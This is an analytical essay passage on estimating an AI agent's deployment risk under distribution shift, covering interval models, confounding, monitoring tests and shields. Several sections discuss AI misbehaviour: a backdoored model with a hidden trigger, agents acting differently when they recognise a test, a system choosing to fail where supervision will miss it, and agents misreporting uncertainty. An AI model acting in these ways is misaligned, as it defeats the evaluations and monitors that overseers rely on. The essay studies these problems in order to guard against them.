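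Access to the model's internals can help, because an evaluator might train a probe, a small program that reads internal activations, to detect whether the hidden switch is on. But Srivastava's method for estimating deployment risk with a probe also needs samples from deployment. Using samples from another distribution instead adds an error of up to L times that distribution's total variation distance from deployment, a distance the evaluator doesn't know.

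Srivastava's formula for combining the probe's outputs is also unreliable. Suppose triggers make up 1% of deployment inputs, the model causes harm on every trigger and never otherwise, and the probe is right 90% of the time. Even with unlimited data, the formula gives a risk of about −0.8% when the true risk is 1%. The formula corrects properly for the probe's mistakes only if half of all inputs are triggers. This error does not affect the first theorem, which is easy to check by hand.

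Srivastava built these models to be as hard to evaluate as possible and states that the results do not imply typical trained models are like them. The results show that a clean test record cannot rule out an agent like B, but they do not show how likely such an agent is.

### Seeing deployment inputs without outcomes

A developer may know more about deployment than a black-box evaluator does. For example, a customer might give the developer a year of past requests before letting the agent work on any of them. The developer then knows what the tasks look like but not how often the agent fails at them.

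Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem domain adaptation. A program learns from labelled examples from one source and must make predictions for another source, from which it has only unlabelled examples. Here the label would be whether the agent fails. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this possible:

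- **Covariate shift:** the same input has the same chance of each label in both places.
- **Similar inputs:** the two sources look alike on a chosen measure of distance.
- **A shared rule:** some rule from a limited class predicts well in both places.

Similar inputs and a shared rule are enough together, even without covariate shift. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not enough.

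One of their examples shows why. The inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The evaluation uses the odd-numbered points, and deployment uses the even-numbered ones. The agent is safe at every point in the evaluation. Any stretch of the line contains about the same share of each group, so comparing the groups stretch by stretch finds almost no difference. The covariate shift assumption holds trivially, because no point belongs to both groups. Yet the developer would have exactly the same data whether the agent was safe at every even-numbered point or failed at every one.

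The two groups have no points in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. This value correctly indicates that the evaluation guarantees nothing. The coarser distance is easier to estimate from samples, but a small value is reassuring only if nearby inputs carry similar risks. Two requests to a real agent are rarely identical, so a developer can seldom check even the assumption that identical requests carry identical risks.

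Reweighting has the same weakness. Ben-David and colleagues describe one case in which reweighting the training examples to match deployment cuts a predictor's error from 100% to 0%, and another in which it raises the error from 0% to 100%. The developer cannot tell from the available data which case applies. The reweighting of coding and correspondence tasks in the previous section was valid only under the assumption that each type of task kept its failure rate.

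*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a version in which the input distance is zero and a perfect rule exists for the target. An agent that reads free text has practically unlimited possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which unlabelled deployment examples provably help, so a customer's old requests are still useful. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that making two sets of inputs look similar cannot create labels where the source contains no information.

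### Where evaluation runs out

**Moves that the test makes impossible.** Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. If the sandbox has no outgoing email, the agent cannot send a confidential file to a stranger, so the count of such emails will be zero even if the agent would send them from a working account. The 3/N rule is misleading here because N should count only visits at which the move was possible, and there were none. Counting failed attempts to send email helps somewhat, but an agent that sees no email tool may never try. Analysts also cannot assume that the sandbox is isolated, because agents under evaluation reached outside systems in July 2026.

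**States missing from the model.** The worst-case calculation moves probability only between states in the model, so it leaves out any deployment situation that fits none of them. The analyst can add a state called "Other" and assume that every run entering it fails. In the example, if v is the chance of moving from W to Other, and the chance of moving from W to D falls by the same amount, the failure probability is (0.007 + v)/0.92. It rises from 0.76% to 1.8% when v is 1%, and to 6.2% when v is 5%. After 2,000 visits to W without anything unclassifiable, v is at most about 0.15% under test conditions, but its value in deployment is still a guess.

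Software that recognised unfamiliar situations could stop the agent before it did harm, but recognising them reliably is hard. In an experiment Plaut reports, an agent playing CoinRun could ask for help when a detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar. Some established detection methods did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at each step, so the longer a level took, the more likely the agent was to ask. Plaut notes that this worked only because running to the wall does no harm in that game.

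**New tools.** A tool added after the evaluation creates a row with no data and changes the existing rows, because the agent may now use the tool in place of other actions. Suppose the agent uses a new tool on 2% of visits to W. If nothing is known about the tool's results and the other probabilities keep their proportions, the worst-case failure probability is 2.9%. The 2% is a guess until the agent has the tool. A developer can run a new evaluation for each tool they add themselves, but not for tools that customers connect later.

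**Users who adapt.** People change their behavior in response to the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing a test driver's help. That result would stop applying if other drivers got used to such vehicles and became more aggressive around them. Some users also look for weaknesses. The same paper notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. In the rewording study described earlier, the choice of wording alone could make a harmful answer far more likely. Someone who finds such a wording can use it every time and share it with others, so its frequency in past traffic is a poor guide to its frequency next month.

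**Agents that alter their surroundings.** Evaluators usually reset the sandbox after each run, but in deployment an agent's changes to files, settings and permissions may persist. Suppose 1% of runs leave a permission looser than before and nobody notices. The chance that this has happened at least once is 63% after 100 runs and 95% after 300. If the looser permission raises the chance of moving from R to U from 5% to 20%, the example agent's failure probability rises from 0.76% to 2.4%. An evaluation with resets would never show this increase, however many runs it included. Long tests without resets would catch some of these effects, but only those that can build up in a sandbox. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that the use of powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, and they advise assuming that distribution shift will occur.

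### Agents that act differently in a test

An agent may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested than it does in deployment. The "situation" in the two-agent argument is then that the agent sees no sign of a test, which may be rare in evaluation but almost always the case in deployment.

Let r be the share of evaluation runs that the agent recognises as tests. If it never fails in those runs, all observed failures come from the remaining share, 1 − r. Dividing the observed failure rate by 1 − r gives the failure rate when the agent does not suspect a test. The table shows this rate for the example agent, assuming that nothing else changes and that the agent never mistakes deployment for a test.

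| Share of evaluation runs recognised | Worst-case failure rate in deployment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.76% |
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 7.6% |
| 99% | 76% |
| 100% | 100% |

If an agent recognizes 100% of tests, the evaluation gives no information about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. In OpenAI's study, a copy of GPT-5.2 classified nearly all conventional evaluations as tests, so the recognition rates in the lower rows are realistic. But an agent can recognize a test and behave no differently, so an analyst also needs to know how much recognition changes behavior.

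Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, built a model that showed this effect clearly. They first trained it on documents stating that it used Python type hints (notes in a program on what kind of value each variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always meant it was being tested. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. After this training, the model wrote more type hints in evaluation than in deployment.

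Hua and colleagues then suppressed the difference by steering. They computed the steering direction from the original model, before the extra training, so an evaluator could in principle use the technique on a model whose test behavior is unknown. The result is encouraging, but they could confirm that steering worked only because they knew how their model behaved in deployment, which is what the evaluator of an ordinary agent is trying to find out. Steering might also remove the agent's suspicion only partly, or change something else that affects its behavior.

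*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses another model whose marker behavior depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. Adding a line to its instructions saying this was an evaluation made the marker more frequent on every dataset. Saying it was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Saying the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Telling an agent that it is deployed therefore does not reliably make a test representative. In this study, unlike Hua and colleagues', steering the activations worked less well than changing the instructions.

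Both experiments used models trained to behave differently in tests. *Value Leakage* (2026) instead examines existing models whose values bias their answers without their saying so. In one task, the researchers added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. With the note, almost all the models mentioned being tested more often and showed much less bias.

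Without the note, most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test. The researchers infer that hidden suspicion was probably not causing the bias, because if it had been, the note would have changed nothing. The note reduced the bias, which is more worrying for someone setting an interval, because in a test they recognise, these models could look less biased than they normally are. The experiment does not show how often they recognise an ordinary test without a note. Some of the models also provide only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out mentions of a test.

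The reason for the change in behavior is often unclear. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be more sycophantic, or eager to meet others' expectations, also made them better at detecting signs of an evaluation. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, steering towards sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering towards scheming. A scheming model would hide bad behavior in a test, but a sycophantic one might misbehave because it thinks researchers want it to. An evaluation could therefore overstate or understate the risk, so an analyst can't assume that all the shift width belongs on one side of the estimate.

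It is also hard to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that probes for this recognition may respond to the format of a prompt instead. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The evaluator could not have corrected the result without a reliable measure of how much the model's behavior changed.

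### Can an assumed set support a safety claim?

An analyst who can't estimate a shift width can still assume one, but the bound then depends on the assumption. Researchers disagree about how much evidence of safety such a bound provides.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue for "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the example, the interval chain would be the world model, "at most 1% of runs end in U" the specification, and the worst-case calculation the verifier. Where people are too complex to predict, the paper proposes listing a set of possible behaviors and requiring the system to be safe under every one of them. An uncertainty set similarly contains the possible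 transition probabilities, and the worst-case calculation checks that the specification holds for all of them.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide, from level 0, where the assumptions are hidden in the training data, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Human experts fully audit a level 3 model, while a level 4 model comes with a proof that it is consistent with the laws of physics. In an interval chain, level 5 would mean letting every transition probability range from 0 to 1. Only a hard limit that held in every possible world, such as a missing permission, could then keep the worst-case failure probability below 1.

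Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The calculation is the same as for errors over long tasks, and it still requires a value for ε, which the proof does not provide.

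They also argue that an AI system could carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world is predictable, so accurate models must be possible. However, such a system's own model might be far beyond what people could build or audit, and an incompetent system can do harm without any accurate model. Their last and most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A stated interval is much easier to dispute than an evaluator's unstated belief that deployment will resemble the test.

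Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's authors, has proposed using data to choose the set. A program starts with a prior distribution over theories of the world and updates it as data arrive. One can then bound the harm from an action by the worst result under any theory that remains plausible. In the example of the two agents, after 10,000 runs without a failure, someone who initially gave B a 50% chance would still give it 47.5%, and someone who started at 1% would end at 0.9%. Whether B counts as plausible therefore depends almost entirely on the prior. The method also relies on neural networks to approximate the updated distribution, and UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* notes that nobody knows how to check efficiently how good the approximation is.

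Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory addresses the problem that the real world may be too complex for any of an agent's theories to be exactly right. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, which fixes some features of the world and leaves others open. The agent judges its options by their worst expected result over the set, much as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. This gives a principled way to act when only part of the world is understood, but someone still has to supply the hypotheses, and at least one must be true. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists as an open problem how to get similar guarantees for agents that could run on real hardware.

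Critics object that the set itself is unverified. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even with a world model and a verifier, someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer to spend the effort on threat modelling, working out directly how a system might cause harm. Critics and supporters both compare the problem with structural engineering. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, likens the proposal to the models engineers use to estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers could check their theory against many bridges under similar loads, but nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

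*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's supporters, argues that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if the prediction is true. A monitor can detect when reality departs from the model and switch to a more cautious controller. Guarantees can also cover short periods, after which the system stops unless it passes verification again. The post claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will succeed.

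In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are both sound and informative for such systems. He thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That last claim goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on an assumption is a good reason to monitor the assumption. His demand for a working demonstration is harder to answer. Another question in the comments is how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, and this is the main difficulty. An interval from 0 to 1 is trivially sound, but supporters have to show that a much narrower one is also sound when people are involved.

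In a post on its alignment research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute raises a different problem, which is that even a valid bound on how often a system fails does not determine which cases it fails in. The institute explains that learning theory usually guarantees success in all but a small share ε of cases and treats the failures as random. In the worst case for safety, a capable system chooses which cases to fail in.

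Suppose an agent takes a million actions and fails in 0.1% of them, and that 1,000 of the million could cause serious harm. If the failures are random, about one will involve a dangerous action, but if the agent chooses when to fail, all 1,000 failures could. A bound of 0.1% on the failure rate is correct in both cases. The analyst could model dangerous actions as separate states with their own intervals, but the agent might choose when to fail based on something the model leaves out, such as whether anyone is likely to notice. *Probabilistic Methods* warns that a system trying to evade supervision might do harm only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail, which ordinary sampling cannot measure. The research it calls for would estimate probabilities too small to sample, but only for a formally specified distribution of inputs, so the developer would still have to know what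 inputs the agent will receive in deployment.

UK AISI thinks tests of current models may be too weak and full formal verification may be too hard, so it hopes to combine mathematical guarantees about training with experiments. It says it is still far from being able to make a safety case this way. Such a case would have to show, among other things, that the system's behavior will stay similar in deployment. *Learning Theory* also lists as an open question whether developers can restrict what a system can do in the small share of cases where the guarantee fails.

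## Setting a width by judgement and checking it in use

An analyst who has no data for setting a shift width can still work out how large the shift would have to be to change the decision. Judging whether a shift could be that large is often easier than estimating its size.

### The break-even width

Suppose the operator of the example agent tolerates an unauthorised action in at most 5% of runs. Let nature move a probability of e from D, the best next state, to U, the worst, at both W and R. No other change within a total variation distance of e does more damage. The equations become

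x = 0.002 + e + 0.1y
y = 0.05 + e + 0.8x

and together they give

x = (0.007 + 1.1e) / 0.92

The break-even width is the shift width e at which the worst-case bound on the failure probability x reaches the tolerated level. It is about 3.5 percentage points per step for a tolerance of 5%, but only 0.2 points for a tolerance of 1%. Two people who disagree about the likely shift may still agree that nobody can rule out a shift of 0.2 points.

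These figures leave out sampling error in the evaluation estimates. With exact binomial intervals, the bound is 2.0% before any shift, and the break-even width for a 5% tolerance falls to 2.4 points. A 1% tolerance has no break-even width, because 1,840 runs with 14 failures cannot support a 1% claim even if nothing changes.

A shift may also affect only part of the chain. The table shows how far each quantity can rise before the failure probability reaches the tolerance, with the other estimates held fixed as far as possible.

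| What changes | In evaluation | Reaches 1% at | Reaches 5% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| W to R | 10% | 13.8% | 53% |
| W to U | 0.2% | 0.42% | 4.1% |
| R to U | 5% | 7.2% | 45% |
| Both moves to U, multiplied by one factor | 1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The last row allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's record of forecasts. A 5% claim for the example agent would still hold under the factor of 4 found for disallowed content, but not under the factor of 21 found over all 20 categories.

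An analyst who computes the break-even width first and finds that the claim fails at 3.5 points may talk themselves into a shift width of 3. It is safer to write down the judged widths, with reasons, before running the calculation.

### Hidden causes and the parameter Γ

Statisticians face a similar problem when they use records of past decisions to predict what a different rule would do. Suppose the developer wants to forbid the example agent's improvised workarounds, so that it always retries after a tool failure. In the records, retries led to an unauthorised action 1% of the time and workarounds 41% of the time. But the agent may have improvised when the error message suggested a retry was hopeless. The recorded retries would then come from the easier cases, and an agent forced to retry every time would take unauthorised actions after more than 1% of retries. The difficulty of the case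 would be a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the choice and the outcome.

The analyst cannot learn the confounder's strength from the data, so assumes a limit on it. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, set this limit with a parameter Γ. Given the confounder, the odds of choosing an action may differ from the odds in the records by at most a factor of Γ, so Γ = 1 means no confounding. For a range of Γ values, they compute the highest and lowest reward that a new policy could earn.

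The agent retried 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. With Γ = 3, the odds in any kind of case lie between 3 and 27, so the agent retried at least 75% of the time in every kind. Cases with a 75% retry rate would be under-represented among the recorded retries by a factor of 0.9/0.75, or 1.2. If all the failures came from such cases, forced retries would fail 1.2% of the time instead of 1%. In general, for Γ up to 100, the limit is

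(0.9 + 0.1Γ)%

This reaches 5%, the present risk after a tool failure, at Γ = 41. Forbidding workarounds would therefore reduce the risk of moving from R to U unless the hidden factor changed the agent's odds of retrying more than 41-fold. This conclusion is strong, but it depends on an assumed parameter.

It is strong because only one kind of decision is confounded and the agent already made the preferred choice 90% of the time. When a hidden factor can distort every decision in a long sequence, the distortions multiply, so a factor of up to 1.5 at each of ten steps can compound to 58. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to sepsis treatment and to a trial for autistic children. With one confounded decision, comparisons between policies still held for Γ above 5, but with confounding at every decision the bounds stopped being informative at about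 1.5.

Kallus and Zhou avoid the multiplication by assuming that past actions do not influence the hidden factor, which may be, for instance, a fixed trait of each patient or a fresh draw at every step. They warn that without such a restriction an analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative". The assumption is doubtful for an agent that changes files and permissions as it works.

Kallus and Zhou tested the bounds on a random walk in which the recorded choices looked like coin tosses. A hidden factor made one choice three times as likely as the other, and which choice it favoured varied, so the true Γ was 3. With Γ set to 3, the bounds contained the true value for all the transition probabilities they tried. An analyst with real records would not know the true Γ. Kallus and Zhou recommend such analyses as a guide to where more data or a randomised trial would be worthwhile. The developer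 here can do better by running the agent with workarounds forbidden, to measure the risk directly instead of assuming a Γ.

### Admitting only models the data could hardly reject

Economists have proposed a rule for choosing the width from the data. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, consider a central bank that sets interest rates with a model it does not fully trust. The bank wants a policy that also works under models close to its own, so it must decide how close those models have to be.

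The rule compares the bank's model with the worst-case model for a given size of set. A statistical test is given a data record as long as the real one, generated by either model with equal chance, and picks the model under which the record is more likely. Its error rate is 50% if the models are identical and falls as they differ more. Under the rule, the bank should guard against worst-case models for which the error rate is still substantial. In the example, with 147 observations, one candidate worst case had an error rate of 25%, and guarding against models that far from the bank's was considered reasonable. The robust policy changed interest rates more aggressively than the ordinary one. It did worse than the ordinary policy if the bank's model was right, but better if the model was wrong in the way the bank feared.

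In the example agent, it would be hard to tell a 5% chance of moving to U from a 7.3% chance after 200 visits to R, because the test would give the wrong answer about 25% of the time. A 7.2% chance is enough to break a 1% tolerance, so the rule gives a useful warning.

With 20,000 visits instead of 200, the same error rate corresponds to a chance of only 5.2%. Like a confidence interval, the set shrinks as evaluation data accumulate, while the possible difference between evaluation and deployment stays the same. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, make this dependence on data explicit by asking how much misspecification a decision maker should fear given the historical record. That is the right question if the record comes from the process the decision maker will face, so the rule suits sampling error much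 better than distribution shift.

Hansen and Sargent also discuss errors that no amount of data can reveal, because two models may agree on everything that happens under the present policy and disagree about events that never occur under it. A critic of the government's model then has to argue from theory or wait for an unprecedented event. Evaluators face the same difficulty with the two agents in the previous section that have identical test records.

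### Info-gap theory and the objection to searching near an estimate

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory uses the break-even width to choose between options. The decision maker states a requirement, such as a failure rate of at most 1%, and starts from a best estimate. An option's robustness is the largest distance from the estimate at which the option still meets the requirement in the worst case. The decision maker picks the most robust option.

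Which of two agents is more robust can depend on the maximum failure rate allowed. Suppose a more careful version of the example agent fails in 0.5% of test runs but takes five times as many steps. A shift of e at every step can then raise its failure rate by up to about 6e. At a tolerance of 1%, the careful version can withstand a shift of about 0.08 percentage points per step, compared with 0.2 for the present agent. At a tolerance of 0.8%, the careful version is more robust, because it can withstand 0.05 points per step and the present agent only 0.03.

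Moshe Sniedovich objects that Ben-Haim's method checks for bad outcomes only near the estimate. Ben-Haim recommends it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be badly wrong, and values near a bad estimate are a poor guide to the true value. Sniedovich calls the result "voodoo decision theory". He has also shown that the method is a special case of the worst-case rule, although Ben-Haim maintains that it differs because its goal is an acceptable result and it sets no outer limit on the uncertainty.

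The two recovery routines compared earlier show that the objection matters. At a 5% tolerance, the new routine can withstand a shift of 3.8 points per step and the current one 3.5, so the new routine ranks higher under info-gap. But the estimate for the new routine comes from only 40 tool failures. If the analyst first adds the exact sampling intervals and measures the shift from there, the new routine can withstand 1.7 points and the current one 2.4, which reverses the ranking.

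Defenders reply that the estimate is still the best one available, so it helps to know how wrong it can be before the decision fails. They also see the method as a way to organise a discussion that would otherwise rely on intuition. This reply is sound as long as nobody treats a large break-even width as evidence that the true shift is small. An analyst should also check specific scenarios far from the estimate. For example, if the agent recognises 90% of evaluation runs as tests and never fails in those, its failure rate in deployment is 7.6%. A 5% claim would then fail, even though a margin of 3.5 points may look comfortable.

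### Writing the claim so that others can check it

A bound is hard to dispute if its author reports only the final percentage. To check it, a reader needs the claim, the states, the intervals, the source of each width and the conditions that would void the result. The following statement for the example agent is invented, including the customer's logs.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 4.5% of runs in this customer's system end in an unauthorised action. The customer tolerates 5%. |
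| States | Working (W), Recovering from a tool failure (R), Done (D), Unauthorised action (U). Every run starts in W. A reviewer identifies U from the access log. |
| Intervals | W to U: 0.03% to 1.64%. W to R: 8.3% to 15%. R to U: 1.8% to 15.5%. R to W: 71.6% to 86.9%. D takes the rest. |
| Sampling widths | Exact binomial intervals from 1,840 independent runs, with 95% confidence that all of them hold under test conditions. |
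| Shift widths | W to R: raised to 15%, the highest monthly rate in the customer's tool logs. W to U: 1 point added by judgement. R to U: 5 points added by judgement. R to W: none, on the assumption that recovery works as it did in the test. |
| Void if | The model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions change; a run enters a situation that fits none of the states; tool failures exceed 15%; or the monitor raises an alarm. |

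The worst-case probabilities are 1.64% for W to U, 15% for W to R, 15.5% for R to U and 84.5% for R to W, which give a bound of 4.5%. Without the two additions made by judgement, the bound would be 2.5%, so they account for nearly half of it. Both additions could grow by 23% before the bound reached 5%.

A reader who disagrees can change one number and recompute the bound. In the evaluation, the agent took an unauthorised action after 25% of later tool failures. Someone who expects most tool failures in deployment to be later ones can enter 25% for R to U. This raises the bound to 6.1%, so the claim no longer holds.

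The bound is valid only if the analyst has listed every possible move, so a single run with an unlisted move shows that the list is incomplete. A higher count than expected, however, may be due to chance, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding when to act on it.

### Testing the intervals while the agent runs

A sequential likelihood-ratio test is such a rule. It compares a claimed rate with a higher rate that would cause concern, and can raise an alarm after any observation.

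For the step from R to U, for example, the claimed rate is 5% and the alternative is 10%. The test starts with a score of 1. After each visit to R, it multiplies the score by the outcome's probability under the 10% rate divided by its probability under the 5% rate. An unauthorised action doubles the score, since 0.10/0.05 = 2. Any other outcome multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

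If the true rate is 5% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. This property makes confidence sequences valid at any time.

If the true rate is 10%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.95) = 0.0207

per visit. Reaching ln 20, which is about 3.0, therefore takes about 145 visits to R. The agent visits R about once in nine runs, so this means roughly 1,300 runs. The next table gives similar figures for other moves. All of them are averages and ignore the small amount by which the score overshoots 20.

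| Move | Claimed rate | True rate | Visits to the state | Runs | Unauthorised actions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W to R | 10% | 20% | 67 | 57 | 0.8 |
| R to U | 5% | 10% | 145 | 1,300 | 17 |
| W to U | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3,900 | 3,600 | 35 |

The first row is the most encouraging because a doubling of tool failures shows up after fewer than 60 runs, usually before it has caused much harm. The developer can detect it from tool logs without deciding whether any action was unauthorised. Monitoring a common event that leads to failures is therefore much faster than waiting for the failures themselves, provided the analyst has identified the right event.

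The test detects larger breaches sooner. If the true rate of moving from R to U were 20%, it would need only about 31 visits. At 7%, however, the score tends to fall, because the observations fit 5% slightly better than 10%. The test may then run for years without an alarm, so the absence of one does not confirm that the rate is 5%.

To check the filled-in statement, the monitor should test the upper end of the interval rather than the original estimate. Distinguishing a rate of 25% from the stated limit of 15.5% takes about 100 visits to R, or 900 runs. An analyst who watches two moves and wants a combined false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 20 can raise both alarm levels to 40. Detecting the doubling from 5% to 10% then takes about 179 visits instead of 145.

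The test can also help in choosing the width. A doubling of the risk at R would usually go unnoticed for the first thousand runs, so an interval meant to cover those runs should allow for it. This applies the central banker's rule to deployment data the agent has not yet produced. The resulting width is a minimum, because the true shift could be larger.

How soon the check can detect a change depends on how quickly reviewers label the runs, as well as on how many runs it needs. A service with 10,000 runs a day reaches 1,300 runs in about three hours. But if reviewers take a week to identify unauthorised actions, the agent will have made 70,000 runs in the meantime, with about 900 unauthorised actions at the doubled rate.

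### Revising the intervals after a change

Once the monitor has shown that a claim no longer holds, pooling the old counts with new data would average two different processes. The simplest response is to discard the counts for the affected state and re-estimate its intervals from later runs. This restores a valid guarantee if conditions have stopped changing, but the new intervals are wide at first.

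Suilen and colleagues revise the intervals gradually. Each interval has a lower and a higher strength, measured in past observations. When new data agree with the interval, the method uses the higher strength, so the data change the interval little. When the observed share falls outside the interval, the method uses the lower strength, so the data have more influence. The interval can move and even widen.

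After many runs, both strengths would be so large that a change would take a long time to register. Suilen and colleagues therefore put a cap on them. Suppose the upper end for R to U is 6%, with a strength of 2,000 visits. After 50 new visits with 10 unauthorised actions, it becomes

(2,000 × 0.06 + 10) / 2,050 = 6.3%

With the strength capped at 50, the same data raise it to 13%. A lower cap makes the method adapt faster but settle more slowly on the right value when nothing has changed.

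The test used a chain of 30 states. One action moved the agent forward with a 95% chance and otherwise sent it back to the start, while the other had these chances reversed. The two actions swapped probabilities after between 100 and 100,000 runs. The revised intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap, which neither of the two other methods in the test did. A lower cap made recovery faster. The test left out Hoeffding intervals because their guarantee does not hold once the underlying probabilities change.

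The result is about finding a good policy again. The agent in the test kept trying other actions part of the time, which helped it notice the swap. The revised intervals still lack a confidence guarantee. A developer could use them to decide quickly what the agent should do next, but a new claim about its failure rate needs intervals with a stated error rate.

### Shields that learn which actions to block

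A shield uses a model to block risky actions before the agent takes them. ProbGuard intervenes in a similar way, but its chain stays fixed during use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that updates its model as the agent gathers experience.

Their shield starts with wide intervals for the transition probabilities and narrows them with the method of Suilen and colleagues. Every 1,000 runs, it recomputes each action's worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe event within the next 100 steps, assuming the safest available choices after that action. It allows an action if this chance is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose chance is within one percentage point of the lowest.

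The agents learned by trial and error in five small simulated environments, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. In one, called crossroads, the agent can take a safe road or a more rewarding one with a small risk at every step. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs without a shield and in none with it. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the shield cut unsafe runs from 99.2% to about 4%. Rewards were also lower with the shield, falling from 9.57 to 5.12 at the crossroads and from 30.35 to 8.27 near the well.

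The shield was less successful in a simulation of two aircraft on a collision course. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, despite the 5% threshold. The agent often reached states where no action met the threshold, and the shield then allowed the least bad ones. The shield also tended to keep the agent on familiar routes, because actions it had rarely tried had wide intervals and so looked dangerous, even when they were safer than the familiar ones.

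A blocked action produces no data that could clear it. Brorholt and colleagues dealt with this by letting the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, 5% of the time. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but few customers would agree to it for an agent with access to their email.

The length of the forecast also mattered. At the crossroads, 40.1% of runs were unsafe with a shield that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the same as with no shield. The risk at each step was so small that the total reached the threshold only when the forecast covered nearly the whole road. A longer task therefore needs a shield with a longer forecast.

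For the example agent, the idea would mean blocking workarounds after a tool failure. If forced retries are as safe as the recorded ones, the chance of moving from R to U falls from 5% to 1%. The failure probability then falls from 0.76% to 0.33%, assuming the chance of returning to work stays the same. The confounding problem applies here too, because the agent may have used workarounds in the cases where a retry would have gone badly.

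Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment does not change and that the possible moves are known in advance. Their largest environment has 2,000 states. The experiments show that a shield can learn unknown probabilities, but they do not test the shield under distribution shift or with a language-model agent.

### When one failure is too many

Monitoring is useful when each failure does limited harm and the operator can fix the problem. In the example, if the risk at R doubles, the agent takes about 17 unauthorised actions before the alarm, seven more than expected at the old rate. If these are unneeded calendar entries, the operator can delete them and fix the agent. But the alarm comes too late if one of the actions wipes the only copy of a company's records.

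Rare failures make this worse. Suppose the claimed rate of such a loss is 1 in 10,000 runs and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The first loss multiplies the score by 10, which leaves it below the alarm level of 20, so an operator who follows the rule waits for at least a second loss. A sensible operator would stop after the first loss, but could not prevent it by doing so.

Plaut proposes training agents to recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives, for example by doing nothing. As the number of agents grows, it becomes impractical for a person to check every action, and the person may respond too slowly. If agents decided when to ask, one supervisor could cover many of them. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, and intends the approach as part of training agents, not for catching ones that misbehave.

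For an irreversible action, the operator therefore needs a safeguard that is in place before the action and does not depend on the agent's account of its uncertainty. The operator can withhold the permission, require a person's approval for that one kind of action, or keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.
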